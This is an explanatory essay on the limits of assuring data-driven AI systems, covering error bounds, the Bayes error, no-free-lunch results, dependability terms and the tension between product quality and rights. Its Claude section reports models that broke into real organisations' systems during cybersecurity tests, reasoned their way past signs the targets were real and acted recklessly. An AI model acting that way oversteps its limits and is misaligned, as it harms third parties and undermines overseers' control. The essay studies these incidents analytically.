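# Can data-driven AI systems be guaranteed free of failures and undesired behaviour? Product quality, human rights and the limits of assurance

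## Data-driven systems and the two standards they are judged by

A data-driven AI system is a product whose behaviour comes, wholly or in essential part, from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, medical image readers, credit scoring tools, driver assistance and chatbots are all data-driven. They all make mistakes, and some of these hurt people, as when an image reader misses a tumour or a scoring tool turns down an applicant who would have repaid the loan. Engineers, regulators and courts therefore have to decide whether makers can guarantee that their systems will not make such mistakes.

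Data-driven AI systems cannot be guaranteed free of every failure and every kind of undesired behaviour. Developers can give narrower guarantees, some of them strong. They may be able to prove that a small system never gives one particular wrong answer within a stated range of inputs, or to show by testing that its errors are probably rarer than some figure. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, does not ask for more than that. Recital 75, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for technical solutions to "prevent or minimise harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour", which allows for some such behaviour to remain. The dispute is over what follows when it does. An engineer may see a risk to reduce to an acceptable level, while a person whom the system wrongly refused a benefit may have a legal claim however low its average error rate is.

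### How a system learns from data

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule, and when the program misbehaves, someone can in principle trace the behaviour to the rule that produced it. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, uses sorting to show how AI systems differ. A list of numbers has one correct ascending order, so a wrong result means a bug in the code. For an AI system, engineers measure the proportion of correct decisions and do not require every decision to be correct.

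Developers build a learned system from examples, typically pairs of an input and the right answer, such as a scan and its diagnosis. They choose a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, and a loss function, which gives each wrong answer a penalty. During training, the numbers are adjusted many times in small steps to lower the average penalty over the examples. Language models need no hand-written answers for much of their training, because the task is to predict the next piece of a text and the text itself contains the answer. Nobody writes down how the finished model should respond to a particular scan or question, and when it responds badly there is usually no single line of code to correct.

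People still make decisive choices in building these systems, including the choice of loss function. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works through a case in which a detector looks for a signal that is present once in a million times. The loss function assigns a loss of 100 to a false alarm and a gain of 1,000,000 to a correct detection. The best possible rule is then to raise the alarm whenever the chance that the signal is real exceeds about one in 10,000. In cases right at that threshold, 9,999 alarms out of 10,000 are false, even though the detector is working as its makers intended. Some errors of a learned system therefore result from a trade-off that somebody chose deliberately.

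Data-driven systems are also developed differently from conventional software. *Artificial intelligence explainability* describes conventional development as moving from requirements through design to code, with tests as the parts are combined; for critical systems, engineers refine the key requirements at every stage and verify that the finished system meets them. Developers of learned systems train a model, measure it against a criterion such as the number of false positives in detecting tumours on X-ray images, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the result.

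That figure has to come from examples the model was not trained on, since a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some of the data as a test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" the field depends on, where developers can do whatever they like with the training set and models are ranked by their results on the test set. The split works less well for models trained on huge crawls of the internet, because outsiders no longer know what was in the training data, which may have included test questions.

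### The distribution behind the data

The value of a test result depends on where the test examples came from. Princeton University's *Introduction to Machine Learning* explains this with an invented study. Researchers draw 200 of a town's 31,000 residents at random and record their height, weight, weekly exercise and calorie intake. They use 160 of the records to fit a formula that predicts weight from the other three quantities, and keep 40 for testing. The average squared error is 100 on both sets, so the formula is typically off by about ten pounds.

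Alice, one of the participants, finds that the squared error for her is 300, which means the formula is off by about 17 pounds. Residents over seven feet tall all report a squared error of 500, or an error of about 22 pounds. Neither report proves the model wrong by the measure its makers used. The fitting procedure minimised the average squared error, which a single person hardly affects, and there are too few very tall people to affect it much. It is even possible, though unlikely, that the average squared error over the whole town is 200 and the 40 test residents happened to be easy to predict, just as the sample in an opinion poll can be unrepresentative.

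Statisticians call the source of such data a distribution: the full range of cases that can occur, together with how often each occurs. They usually also assume that the samples are independent, meaning that drawing one has no influence on which others turn up. A thousand photographs of one street are much weaker evidence about a driving system than photographs of a thousand streets. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the whole arrangement into two formulas. For a model h, a loss function ℓ and n examples, each an input X with its right answer Y, the empirical loss is the average penalty on the examples:

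L̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ)]

The expected loss is the average penalty over the distribution from which the examples came:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L̂ is the error rate in the test and L is the error rate in the long run. Buyers, regulators and the people affected care about L, but developers can compute only L̂ because, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes, they have samples from the distribution and do not know the distribution. The textbook's setting also assumes that the distribution is fixed, which is seldom true in practice.

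In the Princeton notes, gaining weight then becomes fashionable, and everyone eats more and exercises less. The formula fails to predict their weight gain because the researchers fitted and tested it on people who had not yet changed their habits. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The shift need not be dramatic. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* lists, among the problems of AI tools for quality checks in radiotherapy, performance that drifts over time and insensitivity to rare failures that were absent from the training data. Accuracy measured on one dataset often does not hold even on a similar one. The Max Planck Institute's article reports that the ranking of models often carries over from one dataset to another, while the accuracies themselves do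 not. This helps a researcher who wants to know which of two models is better, but is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know how often the better one will be wrong on its own patients.

### What people mean by a guarantee

The word "guarantee" can mean several quite different promises. The most sweeping is that the product will never fail, as when a carmaker advertises a driving system that cannot crash. No maker of a learned system can justify that promise. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* points out that a neural network often has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can test them all. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers largely funded by the US National Science Foundation, found no safety guarantees for the predictions of the complex models of the time. Older branches of engineering do not promise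 perfection either. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes aviation's very strict limit, which still allows a critical function such as flight control to fail with a probability of up to 10⁻⁹ per working hour, or once in a billion hours.

A proof can give certainty under stated assumptions. In the standard example, researchers proved that a small neural network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, satisfied exact safety properties for every input those properties covered, not just for a sample. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such proofs, known as formal verification, as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general models. A proof holds in a mathematical model of the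 world, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that it is only as good as that model. For example, if the model of a braking system includes only dry roads, the proof does not cover icy ones.

Testing supports a weaker claim, a statistical bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level. If a system's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 such trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the rule of thumb that after n trials with no failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. Levy and Perl want to turn such bounds into certificates. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and a statistical test would then show whether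 the system stays under the limit. The bound no longer applies if the inputs in use come from a different distribution than those in the trials.

Sometimes developers promise only how they will act, not how the product will behave. Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will look for severe risks in their models and respond to any they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. The weakest measures for treating risk were those against loss of control over the models. OpenAI scored highest there with 30%, the others scored between 0% and 22%, and no company gave evidence that its measures met the thresholds it had set. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so even a perfect score would show only that the developers had promised to take care.

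The last promise is to pay compensation. A carmaker can promise to compensate everyone its driving software injures without knowing how many people that will be. This promise is useful because prevention has limits. Sánchez and Gómez (2022), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observe that safety regulations reduce the risks of learned systems but do not eliminate them. An injured person may get more from a promise of compensation than from a statistical certificate, but the promise helps prevent injuries only if the prospect of paying makes the company more careful.

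These promises are hard to rank from weak to strong. Tan argues against putting even the guarantees of engineering practice on one scale, because a logical check, a statistical bound and the judgement of an authorised person differ in kind, and each depends on inputs that meet stated conditions. Tan's trial shows how narrow a strong guarantee can be. An AI system wrote a design program for part of an aircraft wing, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Tan does not claim that the structure is safe. The checks covered the geometry, and the stress criteria went to human engineers because the evidence on them was insufficient.

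### Two standards for the errors that remain

By the standard of product quality, a system is good enough if it suits its intended use at an acceptable risk. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) illustrates this with a kitchen knife. The test is how likely the knife is to fail to cut a vegetable when someone cooks in a private household in Europe, and the same knife would probably fail at a different rate in a commercial kitchen. An assessor therefore has to define the use, estimate the failure rate for that use, and then judge whether the rate is low enough. The software engineer Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, defends "sufficient correctness" on similar grounds, arguing that handling or even ignoring a failure often costs less than preventing it, so developers should decide for each application how much confidence each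 important property needs. This is plainly right for a music playlist. For weightier uses, somebody has to set the acceptable level of risk, and Levy and Perl find that no major regulatory framework, whether in the EU, the United States or China, has quantified it.

Human rights are legally protected claims that every person holds, for instance to privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. Judging a system by this standard means checking whether the system and its users respected the claims of the individual affected by a decision, and whether that person can enforce them. *Safeguarding human values* distinguishes a legal right from a mere value on this basis, because someone whose right is violated can seek redress through the law. Many automated decisions are serious enough for this to matter. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* mentions college admission and social benefits, and holds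 that the line between accepted and rejected applicants has moral and legal significance as well as a technical role. A mother who loses a benefit because a system wrongly flagged her still has a claim to it, even if the system handled the other 999 families correctly. However, not every wrong output violates a right. If an official notices the false flag and removes it before anything happens, she may have no grounds for complaint.

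The two standards diverge as a system makes more decisions. An accuracy of 99.9% is excellent for many products, but over a million decisions it means 1,000 errors. The clean run of 3,000 trials described above could not rule out an error rate just below 0.1%, so a system can pass a respectable test and still fail nearly 1,000 people in a million. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers regard MNIST, a classic test in reading handwritten digits, as essentially "solved" at about 99.87% accuracy, which would mean 1,300 misreadings in a million.

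The average also doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose all 1,000 errors fall on a group of 10,000 people with an unusual accent or a rare medical condition. The system is then wrong for one in ten of them and never for anyone else, and its accuracy is still 99.9%. A fault also does more harm when it is copied across many machines. Participants in the NSF workshop remarked that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafely because of the same fault.

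The EU's AI Act combines both standards, and scholars disagree about whether the combination works. Its enforcement relies largely on product safety standards, but Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) reports widely shared concern that a risk-based approach weakens the protection of human rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that treating risk as a quantity is compatible with treating it as harm to rights, provided the analysis starts with the harm to rights that a system's purpose may involve. The case for compatibility is stronger before a system's release than after it. An advance assessment can stop a system whose purpose is unacceptable, or reveal that one group would bear most of the errors. But it cannot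 identify which individuals an acceptable system will get wrong, and what they can claim depends on the remedies available afterwards.

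## Failure and undesired behaviour

Before a maker can promise that a system will not fail, everyone concerned has to agree on what counts as a failure. Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system, has standard terms for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. Service is correct when it carries out the system's intended function. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

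Suppose a programmer types a wrong conversion factor into the software of an insulin pump. The wrong line of code is a fault, which stays dormant until someone enters a dose in the affected units. When a nurse does, the pump computes a dose ten times too high, and that number in its memory is an error. A built-in limit may still flag the number for the nurse to check. If the pump delivers the dose, the service has failed. Engineers can therefore try to keep faults out of the code or use limits to stop errors from reaching the patient, but they do not expect to succeed every time. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it can avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable".

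### Where the definitions strain

An AI image reader may miss a tumour because the training data included too few similar scans, the loss function penalised missed tumours too lightly, or the hospital has a new scanner. The cause is seldom a wrong line of code, and the developers may have done nothing wrong. The 2004 definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error allows for such cases, but someone has to judge what the cause was, and a hospital and a manufacturer arguing over damages will probably disagree.

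Failure is no easier to define. Suppose a contract requires the image reader to find 95% of tumours, and it finds 96%. The system met the contract, but for a patient whose tumour it missed, it did not do what it is for. Avižienis and colleagues can count this as a failure, because they hold that a service also fails when the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". This is sensible, but it means that someone must know the system's function independently of the specification to identify a failure. The developers of a payroll program can usually ask the customer what it should do. But a general chatbot answers questions about tax, grief and chemistry for millions of people, and no customer could say what the right response to each of them would be.

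The definition also takes a system's service to be its behaviour as its users perceive it, but many people affected by learned systems are not users. For example, a credit scoring tool affects loan applicants, but its user is the bank. The 2004 vocabulary covers bystanders under safety, but it defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and a wrongly refused loan would hardly count as catastrophic.

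### From a need to a running system

Shaw explains in more detail how a system can be right by one description and wrong by another. She builds on a distinction between the world, where people have needs, and the machine that serves them. The world contains the actual need and a requirement, which expresses that need as well as people have managed to put it. The machine's side contains a specification, written in terms that programmers can implement, and the running system. A mismatch can arise at each step from the need to the running system, and each mismatch produces a different kind of failure.

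A system can meet its stated requirements and still not do what its users need. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room, where operators could monitor data from the whole site. The plant's managers found that the room gave them less control than they had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around, and they could no longer hear or smell anything in the control room. Nothing in her account suggests that the room malfunctioned. It did what the company had asked for, but the company had not known to ask for a way to preserve these cues.

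A specification can misstate the requirement. Shaw retells a forty-year-old example about a chemical reactor whose computer was instructed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers took this phrase to mean the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the computer left it open, as programmed, and the reactor overheated. A tester who compared the program with the programmers' reading of the instruction would have found no mistake.

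The running system can also depart from its specification, which is what most people mean by a bug. Shaw's example is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file and about 8.5 million Windows computers went down. In Shaw's paraphrase of its initial analysis, the company had validated its code in February and released only data since. The example is especially relevant to learned systems, because their behaviour comes largely from data. A system can also fail even if each of its parts is correct. Shaw recalls a project from the 1990s whose developers assembled a system from reusable components, several of which had each been written to have sole control of the program's main loop.

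Shaw doubts that longer specifications would be enough to prevent all this, because much of what decides whether a system is fit for its purpose is never written down. Some of the context is implicit, so a careful analyst could in principle infer it from other information. The rest is tacit and consists of habits, professional instincts and cultural norms that people follow without being able to state them. Clients leave out what they consider too obvious to mention, and analysts don't ask about things they have never thought of. Even a component's designer may not know what others expect of it. When an engineer working on software for semiconductor plants changed some data that his component collected for internal use, other teams complained because they had come to depend on it, although he had never published it. Fixing a bug could also cause trouble if those teams had already built in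 a correction for it.

Learning from data partly solves this problem, because examples can carry conventions that nobody wrote down. This helps explain why a chatbot can make sense of a vague request. Shaw objects that training data hold only a "digital shadow" of what people know. How much of this knowledge reaches a given model has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may change as models improve. But nobody can check whether a model has learned an expectation that people can't state. Shaw proposes to stop treating specifications as complete and to keep a running record of claims, each with its source and the confidence it deserves. For a system's response time, the record might include a requirement of at most 10 milliseconds in 90% of cases, a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds that deserves high confidence, and an observation of 9 ± 5 milliseconds that deserves little.

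### How AI products fail to work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, had similar difficulty defining what it means for an AI product to work. Fitness for the intended use is an inadequate definition because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the seller's claims is also inadequate, because a seller can choose claims that leave the buyer's problem unsolved. Meeting the expectations of everyone concerned is too broad, since it includes every ethical objection to AI. They instead classified the ways in which products fail. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with journalists' help, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and someone had reported harm. The resulting classification is a good guide to the kinds of failure that occur, but it cannot be used to estimate how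 common each kind is, because the press never hears of some failures.

Some products are built for tasks that are impossible in practice, such as predicting crime. A good prediction would need accurate data on when and where crimes occur, but police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. Better engineering cannot fix such a product because the data it needs do not exist.

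Engineering failures arise from choices made in development. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to detect students who had sent someone else to take their English exams in the UK. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate these results, began cancelling visas. Experts on the two sides of the dispute estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. Raji and colleagues consider this a design failure because the effort went into finding cheats rather than protecting honest students. Bad data can have similar effects. The developers of an Idaho formula for disability assistance had to discard two thirds of their records before building it, and a lawsuit over the resulting cuts revealed serious flaws. Other products lack safeguards against foreseeable mistakes. One smoke detector, recalled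 in 2014, let its owner silence the alarm by waving, and its maker found in testing that other movements could silence it too.

Deployment brings further failures because users and surroundings differ from what the developers expected. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches far more likely. When a user asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, its language model drew the answer from a list of things not to do. Attackers can also cause failures, for instance by wearing a printed mask to fool a face detector.

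The last category consists of false or misleading claims. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition service on members of the US Congress at the default setting, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. However, its marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client did not know that the default needed changing. If a system's function is what it is supposed to do, exaggerated sales claims change that function even when the code stays the same, so the same software could count as working or broken depending on what the buyer had heard about it.

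Raji and colleagues want regulators to ask first whether a product works. If it does not, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market. That is a good reason to begin with failures, but a product that works may still cause harm.

### Harm without a failure

*The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of an EU training text on data protection, gives the example of a chatbot designed to defraud people. When the chatbot works as the fraudster intended and specified, it harms people without failing. Its behaviour is still undesired because the victims have good reason to reject it, and a court can decide the matter without asking whether the software met its specification.

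Most makers have better intentions, and their cases are harder. The same chapter describes a hypothetical company whose smart toys listen to children and adapt lessons to them. The toys do this well, but they also collect information about each child's behaviour and perhaps emotional state. If the company goes bankrupt, its data may pass to a buyer who cares less about children's rights. An engineer could call the collection a failure by arguing that the specification should have limited what the toys store. But parents and data protection authorities can object whether or not the engineer considers it a failure. EU data protection law requires organisations that process personal data to consider the risks to people's rights, whatever the product's specification contains.

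Systems that infer character from faces pose a different problem for the definitions. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on predicting criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Suppose a developer trains such a system on photographs that somebody has labelled "criminal" or "not criminal", and it meets its specification by reproducing 90% of the labels in a test set. Raji and colleagues still regard the task as conceptually impossible, because nothing plausibly connects a face with a tendency to commit crimes. According to the open letter they cite, the only plausible connection is that the category of "criminality" is itself biased. The test would then measure how well the system had copied a prejudice. Every output would be a failure, even if it matched the label, because there is no correct service to deliver.

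It can be hard to prove that a task has no valid basis. Scientists can show that a predictor fails on new data or relies on incidental features of the photographs, but Raji and colleagues concede that such arguments sometimes rest on philosophical or contested grounds, and that critics may need further evidence of failure. It is easier to argue against using such a system. A man whom the police stop because of the shape of his jaw has good reason to object, even if someone later finds a weak correlation between jaw shape and crime, because he has done nothing to deserve suspicion.

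### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

The driverless taxi company Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. In June it recalled 3,871 units of its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the software could allow a car to enter a closed freeway construction zone. Quartz (2026) reported that the system sometimes failed to detect closure signs and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

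The problem continued after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that no injuries or collisions had resulted, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, its only remedy for closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways.

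These incidents were failures even though nobody was hurt. Under the definition used here, a failure is a deviation from correct service, and a driverless taxi is supposed to obey road closures. By the autumn, Waymo had itself reported this behaviour as a defect, so nobody could still argue, as they might have before the spring, that the specification had a gap. A passenger might have noticed nothing wrong, but the behaviour was also undesired, above all by the road workers, who are not Waymo's users.

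One reported cause, overlooking a sign, is a mistake in perception. Another, giving too much weight to other hazards, is a bad trade-off that the car's training may have rewarded.

Several parties made decisions, each on a different question. Waymo decided that its software was defective and reported it, although in June it spoke publicly of "an area of improvement". The Californian department decided that the remaining hazard was unacceptable, and a good overall crash record does not resolve its concern about workers in closed lanes. The department will also decide when the cars may return. Waymo must first provide evidence that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, a category that could cover almost anything.

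### Claude models in real systems

The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

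The test environment clearly failed, since it was supposed to be sealed off. It is less clear whether the models also failed, because they kept working on their assigned task, which was to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was published on 30 July and covered three of the incidents. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model in a test. In September the company revised this verdict and found the behaviour misaligned on two counts: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had pursued the task recklessly, even when this could lead to harm.

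New analysis of the same events led to the change. The July verdict relied on the models' written reasoning, which often described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's researchers then restarted the models from chosen points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model, used only for internal research, had originally stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

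Anthropic names the configuration error as the immediate cause. It also reports that it left some training exercises on respecting boundaries out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

In both verdicts Anthropic was judging its own product, and its researchers sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The organisations whose systems the models entered object whatever METR finds, so the behaviour was clearly undesired even while experts were still arguing over whether, and in what sense, the models had failed.

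### Why the list of undesired behaviour is never finished

Anthropic learned from an incident that its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the models that described the setting as simulated were right this time. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

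A promise that a system will be free of failures refers to a specification. The promise may be impossible to keep or to prove, but both parties can read the specification and see what it covers. A promise that the system will be free of undesired behaviour covers everything that anyone responsible for the system or affected by it would have good reason to reject, including in situations nobody has met yet. A maker could add a clause to the specification that forbids all such behaviour, but no tester could check a system against that clause. If we follow Avižienis and colleagues and count every inadequate specification as a source of failure, failure and undesired behaviour nearly coincide, but only because the promise of no failures becomes just as open-ended.

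People can also have conflicting objections to the same system. The Home Office wanted cheats caught and honest students did not want to be falsely accused, both with good reason. A stricter setting of the voice recognition software would have caught more cheats but also accused more honest students. Unless a system can tell the two groups apart perfectly, every setting leaves somebody with a legitimate complaint, and even a complete list of undesired behaviour would include behaviours that the system could not all avoid at once.

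Almost every failure gives someone a reason to object, so a system free of undesired behaviour would also have to be nearly free of failures. The exceptions are failures that nobody minds, such as the bug in the semiconductor software that other teams had already corrected for. However, a system can meet its specification every time and still behave in undesired ways, as the fraudster's chatbot can. Freedom from undesired behaviour is therefore the stronger demand, and a maker who wants to promise something definite has to name the behaviours that the promise rules out.

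## Errors that learning from data cannot rule out

After a maker names the behaviour to rule out, a system must still be trained to avoid it, and several mathematical results limit what training can achieve. Each limit holds only under certain assumptions, and a maker can sometimes avoid it by building a product to which those assumptions do not apply.

### Cases that look the same

Suppose a clinic's screening tool uses only the result of one blood test. The result is normal for 60% of patients, and 5% of these are ill. It is raised for the other 40%, and 70% of these are ill. The tool has to treat patients with the same result alike, so it makes the fewest errors by classifying everyone with a normal result as healthy and everyone with a raised result as ill. It is then wrong for 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15%, of patients.

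Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach on a task the Bayes error. If X is the input and Y the right answer, it is

L* = E[1 − max_y P(Y = y | X)]

For each input, the best predictor gives the most probable answer and is wrong whenever another answer turns out to be right. The formula averages the chance of such an error over all inputs. More patient records or a larger model would not bring the clinic's error rate below 15%.

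More information about each patient might lower the error rate. Suppose a second test splits the patients with a raised result into two equal groups, and everyone in the first group is ill but only 40% in the second. The tool can now classify the second group as healthy, and its error rate falls to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.11, or 11%. For some tasks, such as adding two numbers, the input fully determines the answer and the Bayes error is zero. The limit therefore applies to a particular task with particular inputs, not to learned systems in general. It is also hard to measure, because developers do not know the true probabilities and may mistake a weakness of their model for error that no model could avoid.

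### What a finite number of examples can show

Now suppose the input does determine the answer, and developers choose from a finite collection H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect. They draw m independent examples and pick a rule that gets all of them right. They may still pick a flawed rule, because a flawed rule can get every example right by luck.

Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Developers who want to keep this chance below δ therefore have enough examples if

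m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With about a million candidate rules (2^20), an error rate of 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance of being misled, the two logarithms in the formula are 13.86 and 13.82, so the developers need about 27,700 examples. Making the chance of being misled a thousand times smaller takes only about 6,900 more, but making the error rate a thousand times smaller takes 27.7 million in total. Under the formula, an error rate of exactly zero would require infinitely many examples. A rule that is wrong only in cases with probability p passes m examples with probability (1 − p)^m, which is above zero for every finite m.

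The one exception would be if the developers knew that every imperfect rule in H has an error rate of at least 1 in 10,000. They could then set ε just below that rate and obtain a perfect rule with probability 1 − δ. But to know this, they would already have to know the distribution.

The derivation also assumes that H contains a perfect rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it does not. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only "out of" in both cases, so if the two phrases are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

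An error can persist through a great deal of training and still be avoidable with a better model. Kalai and colleagues report that when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets it right.

For large networks the bound is too loose to be useful. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so the formula requires about 11 trillion examples to reach an error rate of 0.001. Networks often do well with far fewer, but this bound cannot guarantee that they will.

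### No free lunch

A learner cannot infer anything from examples about cases it has not seen unless it assumes something about which rules are plausible. If a problem has ten possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen seven of them, the other three answers can combine in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, any prediction of the three will contain 1.5 errors on average, the same as tossing a coin. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result by showing that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than another on unseen cases. Xu (2025) concludes in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that nobody can call one learned rule better than another without assuming something about future cases.

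The usual reply to these theorems is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Nearly all the ways of assigning answers to inputs have no pattern, whereas tumours resemble other tumours and sums follow the rules of arithmetic. Xu points out that models can extend what they have learned to new sums, even though no training set contains every possible sum. The theorems still show that every guarantee about unseen cases includes an assumption about the world that the training examples cannot prove, though they do not explain why any particular system fails.

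Some parts of the world resemble the patternless problems in the theorems. For example, knowing the birthdays of a thousand strangers does not help in guessing the next stranger's. This matters for language models because people often ask them for such facts.

### When the cases change

The calculations so far also assume that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% in tests, but 5% of the cases it receives in use are of a new kind. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.95%, if it handles all the new cases correctly, to 5.95%, if it gets them all wrong. The original data cannot narrow this range unless the new cases resemble the old ones in some known way.

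Xu thinks this makes errors inevitable in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past and nobody fixes the tasks in advance. One illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. The argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Xu's, because it shows that past success can't guarantee future success, but a system without a guarantee may still happen to be right. Operators can also restrict the conditions a system faces, for example by keeping a delivery robot inside one warehouse.

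The training data also may not determine which rule a model learns. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google repeatedly trained models with the same data and procedure, changing only the random numbers used. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test set but differed on harder tests, such as retinal images from a type of camera not in the training data. The researchers called this underspecification. Developers can add tests to distinguish such models, but only for differences they think of.

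### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model go wrong, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Some theorems suggest that such inputs always exist, because of how volume is distributed in spaces with many dimensions. In a three-dimensional ball, about 3% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, the figure is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Even a small colour photograph consists of thousands of numbers, each of which is a dimension. If the pictures that a model classifies as cats filled a ball in that space, a tiny change could make the model classify almost any of them as something else.

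Shafahi and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). According to the summary in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the probability that the model misclassifies an input, or would do so after a small change to it, approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem requires the density of the data to stay bounded, so the pictures of a class cannot be concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

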